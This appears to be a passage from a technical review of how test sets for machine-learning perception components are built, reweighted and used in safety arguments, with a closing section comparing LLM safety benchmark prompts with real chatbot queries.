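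Many editing tools are cruder. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that the severity levels in standard collections of altered images are software settings, chosen more for controlled variation than for physical realism. "Level 3" fog isn't tied to a visibility in metres, so testers can't tell whether it falls inside the ODD.

### A process for choosing what to add

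Sahu and Carlan, who raised the concern about coverage in safety arguments, also propose a way to respond to it. They borrow from defect-based software testing, in which a good test is one that can reveal a potential fault at reasonable cost. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as k-projection coverage, and identify the kinds of defect it addresses.
2. Measure the test set. If it misses the target, add examples.
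3. Run the model on the new examples. If it performs worse on them, they have exposed a weakness.
4. If necessary, repeat the process with another measure, to look for other kinds of defect.

Testers can use the coverage measure to find combinations to add, but they still have to judge each one. One of Sahu and Carlan's examples is sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, which would raise the score but might take years to photograph.

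The third step can also distort the test set. Sahu and Carlan suggest using the drop in performance as a filter to control the set's size and quality. If testers applied that filter image by image, and the detector failed on 100 of 500 new foggy images, they would keep the 100 failures and discard the 400 passes. The measured failure rate in fog would then be 100% instead of 20%. A safety argument depends on the passes as much as the failures, so testers should keep every valid new image, whether the detector passes or fails.

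Sahu and Carlan tried the process on two components. One recognises stop signs, and they tested it on the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB. The other marks which pixels of an image show railway track. They trained it on 4,200 images taken from trains and trams, tested it on 1,000 more, and scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over the classes.

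| Component | Measure | Original images | Change to the images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | False negative rate | 3.33% | Artificial snow | 32.6% |
| | | 3.33% | Edits to fill missing activation patterns | 98.33% |
| Railway tracks | mIoU | 57.68% | Artificial fog | 43.87% |
| | | 57.89% | Random pixel noise | under 5% |

The railway images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.71%. But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so no pair included fog. Sahu and Carlan added fog to all 1,000 test images.

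### What the drops show about real operation

All four drops come from edited images. Sahu and Carlan meant for testers to collect new data on a test track or in the real world, but they lacked the resources to do so themselves. They leave open whether synthetic data can replace such data.

The 98.33% figure is the weakest evidence of how the model would perform on real roads. Sahu and Carlan altered these images to produce combinations of neuron activity that the test set lacked, which gave complete coverage of pairs of neurons. That goal does not require an image to stay realistic, or even recognisable. If an edited image no longer looks like a stop sign, the model is right not to report one, and the "false negative" is an error in the label.

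The pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, that is about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white, far more noise than a working camera normally produces in daylight. The result might still matter for a faulty sensor.

The snow and fog results are more informative, because they compare the same scenes with and without the weather. They show that both models are sensitive to these particular edits. To find out whether such edits predict performance in real weather, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many segmentation models on two collections. One was ACDC, which has real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The other was a set of clear street images with 15 kinds of artificial alteration at medium strength. They then calculated how closely the models' scores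 on the two collections were correlated:

| Artificial alteration | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |

Agnihotri and colleagues found that models that did well in artificial snow also tended to do well in real snow, but performance in artificial fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog, probably because the standard artificial fog they used doesn't depend on distance. Performance on images overlaid with a translucent picture of frost was a better guide to performance in real fog. They conclude from the averages that altered images are a reliable proxy for comparing models, which is reasonable for overall robustness but not for robustness to fog.

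Even a perfect correlation would only help to rank models. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would be 1 and each artificial score would still be 20 points too high. The stop-sign result is therefore a good reason to suspect a weakness in snow, but 32.6% is not an estimate of how many signs the model would miss on a snowy road. The 14-point drop for railway tracks is even weaker evidence, because it concerns segmentation in artificial fog, where the correlation was low. It does establish that a test set with 99.71% coverage did not test performance in fog, and that images of real fog should be collected.

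Newer image-editing tools simulate weather more convincingly than older ones. Ruck and colleagues used two rule-based programs and four generative AI models to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear images. Three AI models then judged whether each result looked like the intended condition and preserved the scene. They accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based program. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night remained difficult.

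The judges also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and for most conditions the leading editors matched or beat the real photographs. An edited image can hardly be more real than a photograph, so their verdicts may have depended on how typical the weather looked. Two of the judges came from companies whose editors were in the comparison, and no people checked the verdicts. Testers need images that affect the detector as real weather does, which is not quite the same as looking realistic. Agnihotri and colleagues found their best match for snow, although their artificial snow looked different from real snow to a human observer. Testers can check whether images have the right effect on the detector only by comparing them with some real examples.

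Generative editors can also introduce errors. *RealWeather* (2026) describes a system for changing the weather in driving videos and shows that glare in a real image can turn into unnatural precipitation if developers leave out one stage of the system's training.

### Generating tests from a latent space

Testers can also choose a point in a latent space and have a decoder turn it into an image, instead of editing the weather in an existing one. Kang, Feldt and Yoo developed SINVAD, an early tool of this kind, because real images are expensive to collect and difficult to sample at random.

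Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) introduced CIT4DNN, a test generator based on their earlier coverage measure, in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*. CIT4DNN uses the same kind of autoencoder, with 20 intervals per dimension, and builds a list of cells that includes every possible combination of three intervals. It then picks a point in each cell and decodes it, so the test set has 100% 3-way coverage.

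Testers can also target rare inputs by restricting the points to a thin outer shell of the map. If a point falls outside the shell, a solver replaces it with a point from the same cell that is inside the shell. In a two-dimensional example, the shell runs from 2.90 to 3.26 units from the centre, and the solver moves one point to (−0.2, 3), which is 3.01 units out. For handwritten digits, CIT4DNN covered a shell containing about 0.01% of the distribution with 16,000 images in 74 seconds, while random sampling drew 1.5 billion points in an hour and reached 88% coverage.

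Nobody labelled the generated images. CIT4DNN instead runs two models and counts a failure when they disagree, or, for tasks such as steering, when their answers have opposite signs and differ by more than a set amount. The failure rates were:

| Task | Central 99% of the map | Rare shell | Most that real test images could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
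| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| Aircraft heading on a runway | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Steering a simulated car | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

Dola and colleagues conclude that failures become more common as inputs become rarer. This held for four of the five tasks, but not for steering.

The last column, which is not in their study, is a reason for caution. Two classifiers can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The digit classifiers had error rates of 0.95% and 1.47% on real test images, so they could disagree on at most 2.4% of them. They disagreed on more than twice that share of the generated images from the ordinary part of the map. These generated images must therefore be harder to classify than the real test images, possibly because some of the digits are blurred or ambiguous.

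To check realism, Dola and colleagues compared the features of generated and real images using three standard measures, and inspected samples. They found the tests as realistic as anything else their autoencoder could produce, so the tests' realism depends on how good the autoencoder is. They made these comparisons only for the central 99% of the map. The rare shell had the most failures, and they acknowledge that images from far enough out will stop resembling the training data.

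### Moving from one class towards another

*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, June 2026) presented LATTE, which starts from real images instead of empty cells. LATTE encodes two images from different classes, such as an 8 and a 9, and moves the first image's encoding three tenths of the way towards the second's. It then replaces the resulting values with the nearest entries in a fixed list of 512 codes learned from real data, which is meant to keep the image plausible, and decodes them.

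LATTE counts a failure when the tested model changes its prediction or when two models disagree. With 10,000 generated digits and two models, it found 2,756 disagreements, compared with 718 for CIT4DNN and 264 for SINVAD. It also found the most failures in every other comparison. The counts are not entirely consistent, since the study reports 2,875 failures for one digit classifier in its main results and over 4,300 elsewhere for the same classifier and step size.

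A changed prediction is a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same. Duan and colleagues check this indirectly by measuring how far each image has moved from its original in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The average distance was 0.112 for digits and 0.066 for ImageNet photographs, lower than for the two rival tools they compared. But these averages are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real images of different classes are. If real 8s and 9s are only slightly more than 0.112 apart, an image could change from one to the other without the check detecting it. Larger steps produced both more failures and larger distances, as would happen if some of the images were really changing class. Duan and colleagues say that a changed prediction is a sign of instability, not definite proof of an error.

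Studies with human judges suggest that labels often change. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to classify images from five generators. When SINVAD altered house numbers, people recognised 90% of the results as digits, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. An automatic check had accepted all of them because it tested only whether an image resembled the training data, not which digit it showed.

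Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with 364 people and newer generators, including diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing noise. A search algorithm altered each generated image until a classifier changed its answer, and two people then judged the result. With diffusion models and the larger of two step sizes, they found:

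| Intended subject | Apparent failures | Both people found it valid | Valid and still the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 87 | 35 | 12 (14%) |
| House number | 95 | 22 | 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 object | 87 | 54 | 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 (53%) |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 (86%) |

For house numbers, at most a few of the 95 apparent failures were clear mistakes by the classifier. Diffusion models did much better on photographs, and current image generators would probably do better still. But the difference between 4% and 86% means that testers can't assume a rate for a new task. They have to ask people to label at least a sample of the generated images, which is some of the work that generation was supposed to save.

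### Reweighting an enriched test set

However testers fill a gap, the test set ends up with more rare inputs than the system will meet. Suppose they have 500 clear images with 5 failures and 500 foggy images with 100 failures. The raw failure rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%, but that would be the rate in use only if half of all driving took place in fog. Weighting each condition by its share of operation corrects this. If fog makes up 1%,

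weighted failure rate = 0.99 × 5/500 + 0.01 × 100/500 = 0.99% + 0.20% = 1.19%

They can get the same result by weighting each image by its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the test set. A foggy image then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a clear one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

The calculation works only if testers know how common fog is, and any error in that share carries through to the result:

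error in the weighted rate = error in fog's share × (failure rate in fog − failure rate in clear weather)

Here the two failure rates differ by 19 percentage points, so each extra point of fog adds 0.19 points:

| Fog's true share of operation | Weighted failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 1.19% |
| 2% | 1.38% |
| 5% | 1.95% |

If the maximum allowed failure rate were 1.25%, the detector would pass with 1% fog and fail with 2%. Testers who are unsure of the share of fog should report the range of results instead of a single figure. If the failure rates in fog and clear weather were the same, the share wouldn't affect the result.

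Enriching the test set also makes the estimate of the average less precise. With 500 images of each kind, chance variation in the weighted rate is about 0.9 percentage points either way, compared with 0.7 for a random sample of 1,000. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the clear images, which make up 99% of the images seen in operation but only half of the test set. But the testers know the failure rate in fog to within about 3.5 points, while the random sample would have had only about ten foggy images. If possible, they should add the foggy images to the original random sample instead of replacing part of it, so that the estimate of the average loses no precision.

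Reweighting corrects the share of foggy images in the test set, but not the mix of light and dense fog among them. Suppose the detector fails on 5% of images in light fog and 35% in dense fog, and the test set has equal numbers of each. The failure rate for fog is then 20%. If nine tenths of the fog on the road is light, the failure rate for fog on the road is 8%, and the weighted total should be 1.07%. Testers could correct this by weighting light and dense fog separately, but they would need to know how common each is on the road. Reweighting also can't correct for artificial fog that is easier or harder for the detector than real fog.

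Images from a latent space are harder to weight, because nobody knows what share of operational inputs falls in each cell of the map. Testers could weight a cell by its probability under the generator, but that describes the training data rather than operation. With those weights, the rare shell in the digit experiment would make up about 0.01% of inputs, so even a failure rate of 20% there would add only 0.002 percentage points to the average. For a tool that searches for failures, such as LATTE, the share of images that fail depends on how far the tool moves them, so it isn't a failure rate for any condition of use. If such images reveal a weakness, testers can look for real inputs with the same properties and measure the failure rate on those.

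## Failure rates by operating condition and the safety argument

A reweighted failure rate describes only the detector, but a safety argument usually needs a claim about the whole system. Engineers therefore start with the rate of dangerous events they can accept and work backwards to the detector failure rate they can allow.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the sign-detecting component to miss a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations. The component examines 12 images of each sign and needs at least six detections to confirm it, so it misses the sign if it fails on seven or more images. If p is the miss rate per image and the images are independent, then

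probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

This reaches the 0.02% limit when p is 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives 0.005%, and calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images to measure p closely enough.

Successive images of one sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If fog hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose fog affects 0.1% of taxi operations, and the detector misses the sign in 90% of images in fog and 9.9% of images otherwise. Its average miss rate is 9.98%, so it meets the requirement. But the component misses almost every sign in fog, and therefore about 0.1% of signs overall, five times the 0.02% limit. Pai's requirements include that limit, so testers could discover the problem by testing whole approaches to a sign. They would need far fewer tests if they measured the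 miss rate in fog separately.

### Counting successes in each situation

In August 2026, researchers in Munich published a method for building up a claim from separate conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence lies behind each estimate. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the ODD into situations. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, high wind and night, give eight.
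2. In each situation, count the detector's successes, r, and failures, s.
3. Turn the counts into three shares that add up to 1: belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).
4. Calculate the expected success rate, which is belief + a × uncertainty. Here a is the success rate assumed before any tests, normally 0.5.
5. Combine the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs.

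A situation with no tests has an uncertainty of 1 and an expected success rate of 0.5, so the results explicitly show where evidence is missing. As tests accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the starting assumption of 0.5 matters less.

Developers can also get the counts from cars in use by running a new detector in "shadow mode", where it processes real images but doesn't control the car. If the car's other sensors indicate an 80% chance of rain, a miss counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry conditions.

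Herd and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, and it recovered the failure rates they had built in. They then trained a detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. The results for people were as follows. The last column, which is not in their study, gives ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the same counts:

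| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 | 65–66% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 64–66% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 | 53–63% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 8–45% |

The pooled recall of 0.653, based on 24,650 people, is about right for a clear day but far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. The uncertainty of 0.083 depends only on the number of tests, so it is not a margin of error. The ordinary confidence interval for 5 in 22 is 37 percentage points wide.

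Herd and colleagues say the detector needs improvement where recall is clearly inadequate, and testers need more data where recall looks adequate but the evidence is thin. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group. But even the upper end of the recall interval, 45%, is well below the pooled recall. If the 22 people count as independent tests, the detector is weak in these conditions, and more testing would only measure that weakness more precisely.

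### The combined estimate

When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the expected recall was again 0.6532. This agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is right, because they took the frequency of each situation from the same data. Multiplying each situation's share of the people by the recall there and adding the results gives the number of people found divided by the total number of people.

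The uncertainty did rise about 21-fold, from 0.00008 for the pooled estimate to 0.0017. In subjective logic, that is equivalent to having tested about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, and it would widen the 95% interval from about ±0.6 to about ±2.8 percentage points. Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate can be overconfident.

This criticism is mistaken for average recall on a random sample of independent tests, because the ordinary margin of error is correct however much recall varies between situations. The factor of 21 seems to come mainly from the rule for combining situations, which averages their uncertainties. A situation with nᵢ of the n people has a weight of nᵢ/n and an uncertainty of about 2/nᵢ, so it adds about 2/n to the total, whatever its size. With k situations, the combined uncertainty is therefore about k times what it would be if all the data were pooled.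 Five kinds of weather and three times of day make 15 situations, which gives a factor of about 15, and uncertainty about their frequencies adds more. Dividing the same data more finely would increase the combined uncertainty further, without any new evidence about the detector.

A gap in the data can also disappear from the combined estimate. If testers take the frequencies from a test set with no fog, fog gets a weight of almost zero, so its uncertainty of 1 hardly affects the total. Testers can avoid this by estimating the frequencies from driving records. If the records show that fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of driving and testers have no images of it, they can assume that the detector always fails there and add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

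### Assumptions behind the counts

Herd and colleagues treat the tests in each situation as independent trials with a fixed chance of failure, but the tests on the 22 people in fog are unlikely to be independent. If fog is as common in the validation images as in the whole collection, about 18 of the 10,000 images are foggy, and perhaps one or two of those show dawn or dusk. The 22 people may therefore come from a few streets and one bank of fog. If they were equivalent to only eight independent tests, of which the detector passed two, the interval would run from 3% to 65%. Its upper end would almost reach the pooled recall, so the evidence of a weakness in fog would be much less convincing.

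The failure rate may also vary within a situation. Herd and colleagues mention that a detector may miss people in dark clothing more often at night, and that missing someone nearby matters more than missing someone far away. Defining situations more narrowly would reduce the variation, but ten conditions with three values each would give more situations than there were people in the experiment, so the starting assumption would determine most of the results.

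Failure rates can also change over time. CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight, so thousands of successes from last year could hide a recent decline. Counts collected before retraining come from a different detector.

The method is most vulnerable to wrong condition labels, which make the estimate for a rare condition both too optimistic and too confident. Suppose 1% of the people from clear days are mislabelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 42 people, of whom the detector found 28, so recall in that situation appears to rise from 23% to 51%. The uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030 because the situation seems to have more evidence. Herd and colleagues moved results between situations in the same way and found that recall in the rare situation rose visibly. They report that uncertainty also rose, but their formula implies that it falls for any situation that gains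 tests.

### Spending a limited budget on risky conditions

CUBICS can show where evidence is thin, but testers with a limited budget still have to decide what to test next. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing images by risk. Hüger, who works at the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to suggest conditions in which a pedestrian detector might fail, then reviewed the list by hand. Each condition gets a weight based on four judgements:

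weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is how bad a miss would be, exposure is how plausible the condition is in use, and overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the detector too much. Detectability is how easily the detector should cope with the condition. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its conditions.

Hüger scored 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving images, and selected the 200 with the highest scores:

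| Condition | Weight | Share of all 1,000 images | Share of the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.5% |

A small detector, YOLOv8n, missed at least one pedestrian under a listed condition in 98.5% of the selected images, compared with 34.0% of 200 random ones. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the risk scores. An image can count only if its score is above zero, and 634 of the 1,000 images scored zero, so random selection could reach only about 37% on average. The 34.0% result implies that the detector missed someone in about 93% of the random images with scores above zero. Ranking by weight therefore added only five or six percentage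 points over choosing at random from the 366 images with scores above zero.

Failures were also very easy to find, since the detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set and 87.3% in the selected one. It did better on the supposedly riskier images partly because its own detections had helped to select them. If it found nobody in an image, it couldn't tag the image as containing a crowd, a distant pedestrian or someone behind a vehicle. The selection could therefore leave out images in which the detector missed everyone, which are among those testers most need to see.

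The selection included both night images but none of the three with glare, because a distant pedestrian scores higher than glare. Hüger suggests reserving part of the budget for each condition, which would solve this problem whenever such images exist. The protocol also requires testers to report, alongside the results, which conditions had too few tests, though it doesn't set a minimum. For a safety argument, this rule is more useful than the 98.5%, because a reader who knows that the detector was tested on two night images and none with glare won't take the results as evidence about either condition.

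### Dividing the input space into small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same weighted sum to much smaller regions. They divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. Then:

failure rate = Σ (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

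Their main example uses points in a square, each with one of two labels. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the existing data. To estimate the failure rate in a cell, they generate random points there and compare the model's answers with the cell's label.

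That label comes from the labelled examples in the cell. If these disagree, Zhao and colleagues assume the worst and set the failure rate to 1. If there are none, they run the model on random points in the cell and treat its majority answer as correct. This assumes that the model is right more often than not in every empty cell. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell therefore gets a failure rate of zero there, whereas CUBICS would give that cell an uncertainty of 1.

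The published estimates suggest that this matters:

| Data | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial data, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial data, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from operation. If so, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and the two columns should roughly agree. The columns differ most for the sparse artificial data, where more cells are likely to be empty. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the models' robustness to small changes, but treating empty cells generously would also lower them.

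They also give an upper limit of 0.4899% for the main example, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the amount added in the published limit matches 1.96 times the figure they list as the variance. If that figure is the variance, the limit should be about 0.9%, still only half the test error.

For images, the number of cells is a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues divided an 8-dimensional latent space for MNIST and a 16-dimensional one for CIFAR-10 into cells. They evaluated only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, CIFAR-10 took about 43 hours. They suggest assigning the remaining cells either the average failure rate or a worst-case rate of 1. If the evaluated cells cover 99% of the inputs seen in operation, the worst-case rate adds one percentage point to the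 estimated failure rate, which is too much for most safety targets. Using the average adds almost nothing, but it requires assuming that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

A classifier's failure rate alone is not enough for robots and vehicles, so *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds the method into a complete safety argument. It derives the classifier's permitted failure rate from a hazard analysis, as Pai does, and demonstrates the approach on an underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle. The argument about the classifier depends mainly on engineers having carried out the main steps of the cell method rigorously, so a reviewer would have to examine how they labelled the empty cells as well as the final figure.

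### How far the evidence supports the claim

Engineers often put the case for trusting a piece of evidence in a separate confidence argument. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, start from a performance claim of the form

P(the output meets the safety requirements | the input meets the stated assumptions) > target

A test result supports this claim only if good performance on the test set implies good performance on all the inputs that meet the assumptions. Burton and colleagues list four things developers should show to justify that step:

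- The test set can expose the faults that would violate the requirements.
- It represents the inputs in operation.
- The measured score is related to the performance that the claim is about.
- The result extends to the whole input domain, even if some causes of failure are unknown.

Coverage helps mainly with the first and the last. Burton and colleagues illustrate the first with a pedestrian detector. They looked for parts of the network that respond to the lower half of the body, then masked that half of each detected person in 383 street images from Munich. Ten such parts were active for 80% to 85% of people before masking and for only 5% to 25% after it. They see this as a reason to check whether the test set could expose failures on people whose legs are hidden, for example by a pushchair. The result gives testers a feature worth adding to their coverage measure, but it doesn't establish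 that the detector misses such people, since Burton and colleagues picked those parts for responding to legs and other parts might compensate.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) call the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation the "assurance gap". They distinguish four levels of uncertainty, adapted from work by Dow. The first two are chance variation and statistical confidence, and an ordinary interval such as 8% to 45% covers both. The third is whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for example whether a few images from one or two foggy mornings represent fog in general. The fourth is whether engineers understand the problem well enough to know which features matter. More images of the same kind narrow the interval but don't reduce uncertainty at the third and fourth levels,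 so Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument also needs qualitative reasoning.

### What the standards ask of test data

AMLAS, the process that Borg and colleagues followed for their emergency brake, is the most explicit about where data fit into the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

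1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the safety claim.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Specify and justify the data for training, validation and testing.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements in the complete system.

If verification reveals a weakness in fog, developers may have to return to the second stage to revise the requirements and to the third to collect more data.

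Under related guidance from the University of York, data should be relevant, complete and balanced. Data are relevant if they match the intended domain, so German road signs aren't relevant to a system for British roads. Completeness concerns how examples are distributed across the input domain "and subspaces of it", including whether suitable combinations of features are present. This is close to coverage in a feature subspace, but developers have to decide which subspaces to examine and what makes a combination suitable.

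ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. It calls the circumstances that expose such limitations "triggering conditions". According to Burton and Herd, developers must set an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a tolerable accident rate, and reduce the number of dangerous conditions that nobody has identified. They can test known triggering conditions directly, but they must rely largely on judgement to estimate how many unknown ones remain, since a test set covers only conditions that someone has recorded.

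*Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It describes properties that developers can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk", but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. The August 2024 draft has a separate clause on data. An article in the trade magazine All About Industries describes the data set as part of the system's specification under this standard, because the system will fail if critical scenarios are missing. Developers still have to work out which scenarios are critical for their own system.

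### Restricting the operating conditions

If testers can't fill a gap, the manufacturer can exclude the untested conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). In the safety argument, the manufacturer then has to show that the car won't rely on the detector in fog, rather than that the detector works there.

A driverless car has to recognise fog in time and reach a safe place to stop, even if it enters a fog bank at speed. Its fog sensor also needs tests. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor misses fewer than 10% of foggy situations, testers need 29 independent passes and no failures. They still have to record fog for these tests, but they no longer have to label the pedestrians in the recordings.

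In a car with a human driver, restricting when an emergency brake operates can increase the danger. A brake that detects 23% of pedestrians in fog will prevent some collisions that would happen if it switched itself off. Switching it off makes sense if false alarms are dangerous or if drivers would otherwise rely on it too much, but the manufacturer would need evidence of that.

Restriction also works only for conditions someone has named. Fog is easy to exclude, but the novelties EASA describes lie inside the ODD as written, so the car gets no signal to stop relying on the detector. Burton and Herd recommend starting with tight restrictions and loosening them as operating experience confirms the assumptions. But the early records will come mostly from the permitted conditions, so they can't show whether allowing fog is safe.

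### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs without a list of conditions. One such method, SafeML, collects a batch of recent inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the training data's. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can ask a person to take over. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) replaces this yes-or-no result with a continuous estimate of the model's error rate, so developers can, for example, set a stricter limit near a school.

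In one artificial driving example, Farhad and colleagues estimated that the monitor needed 140 inputs to measure a distribution. At ten images per second, collecting them would take 14 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 190 metres. A monitor this slow might detect a change in the weather, but it can't respond in time to protect a pedestrian who steps out in an unfamiliar costume.

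Developers have to calibrate the monitor on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Farhad and colleagues used artificially corrupted images of traffic signs for this. As with artificial fog, a monitor that responds well to artificial corruption may not respond the same way to real conditions.

Burton and Herd identify further difficulties in arguing that such a monitor makes a system safe. Developers must define which inputs count as familiar, which is hard if they don't fully understand the input domain. They must measure how reliably the monitor recognises inputs that are by definition rare. They must also show that unfamiliar inputs cause the detector's failures. Many of these inputs may be harmless, in which case the monitor raises false alarms, and the detector may also fail on inputs that look ordinary.

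A monitor of this kind also compares inputs with the training data, not the test set. If the training data include plenty of fog but the test set has none, the monitor raises no alarm in fog, although nobody has measured how well the detector performs in it.

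## Test prompts and real use of language models

Developers of large language models have no agreed list of operating conditions, whereas a carmaker can list the kinds of weather and road its pedestrian detector has to handle. People ask the same chatbot for a poem, a diagnosis or a database repair, and nobody can name in advance every feature of these requests, or prompts, that might cause the model to fail.

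The operating distribution also shifts with the news, the school year and the new uses people find for a model. In long tasks, the model's own actions determine which inputs come next. An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, for example by running a program and reading the result. If a coding agent deletes a file, it may later get an error message that a more careful agent would not. If a new model has a 1% chance of acting differently from the old one at each step, it will depart from the old model's path in about 63% of 100-step tasks, and the inputs recorded from the old model after that point will no longer apply.

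### Comparing test prompts with real ones

Testers can describe prompts with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They usually treat the lists as arrows and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Testers can then group similar prompts into clusters, name the topic or skill in each, and compare each cluster's share of the test set with its share of real use. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered the prompts in several safety benchmarks (standard test sets) and found gaps and redundancies.

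Kaur compared two of these benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. To see whether the choice of embedding affected the result, Kaur used two: TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and a neural embedding model. The average similarities were:

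| Comparison | TF-IDF | Neural embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries under either embedding. Kaur concludes that the benchmark prompts come from a narrow region and don't represent ordinary use.

That is probably right, but average similarity is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose real use consists of 100 equally common topics, and two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. A test set spread over all 100 topics and a test set containing only one of them would both have an average similarity to real use of 0.01. To interpret the low figures in the second row, testers would also need to know how similar real queries are to one another. Measuring the share of real queries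 that have a test prompt nearby would be more informative.

Kaur also points out that ordinary queries are only part of what a model receives. Prompts designed to resemble attacks should differ from ordinary queries. They may closely resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

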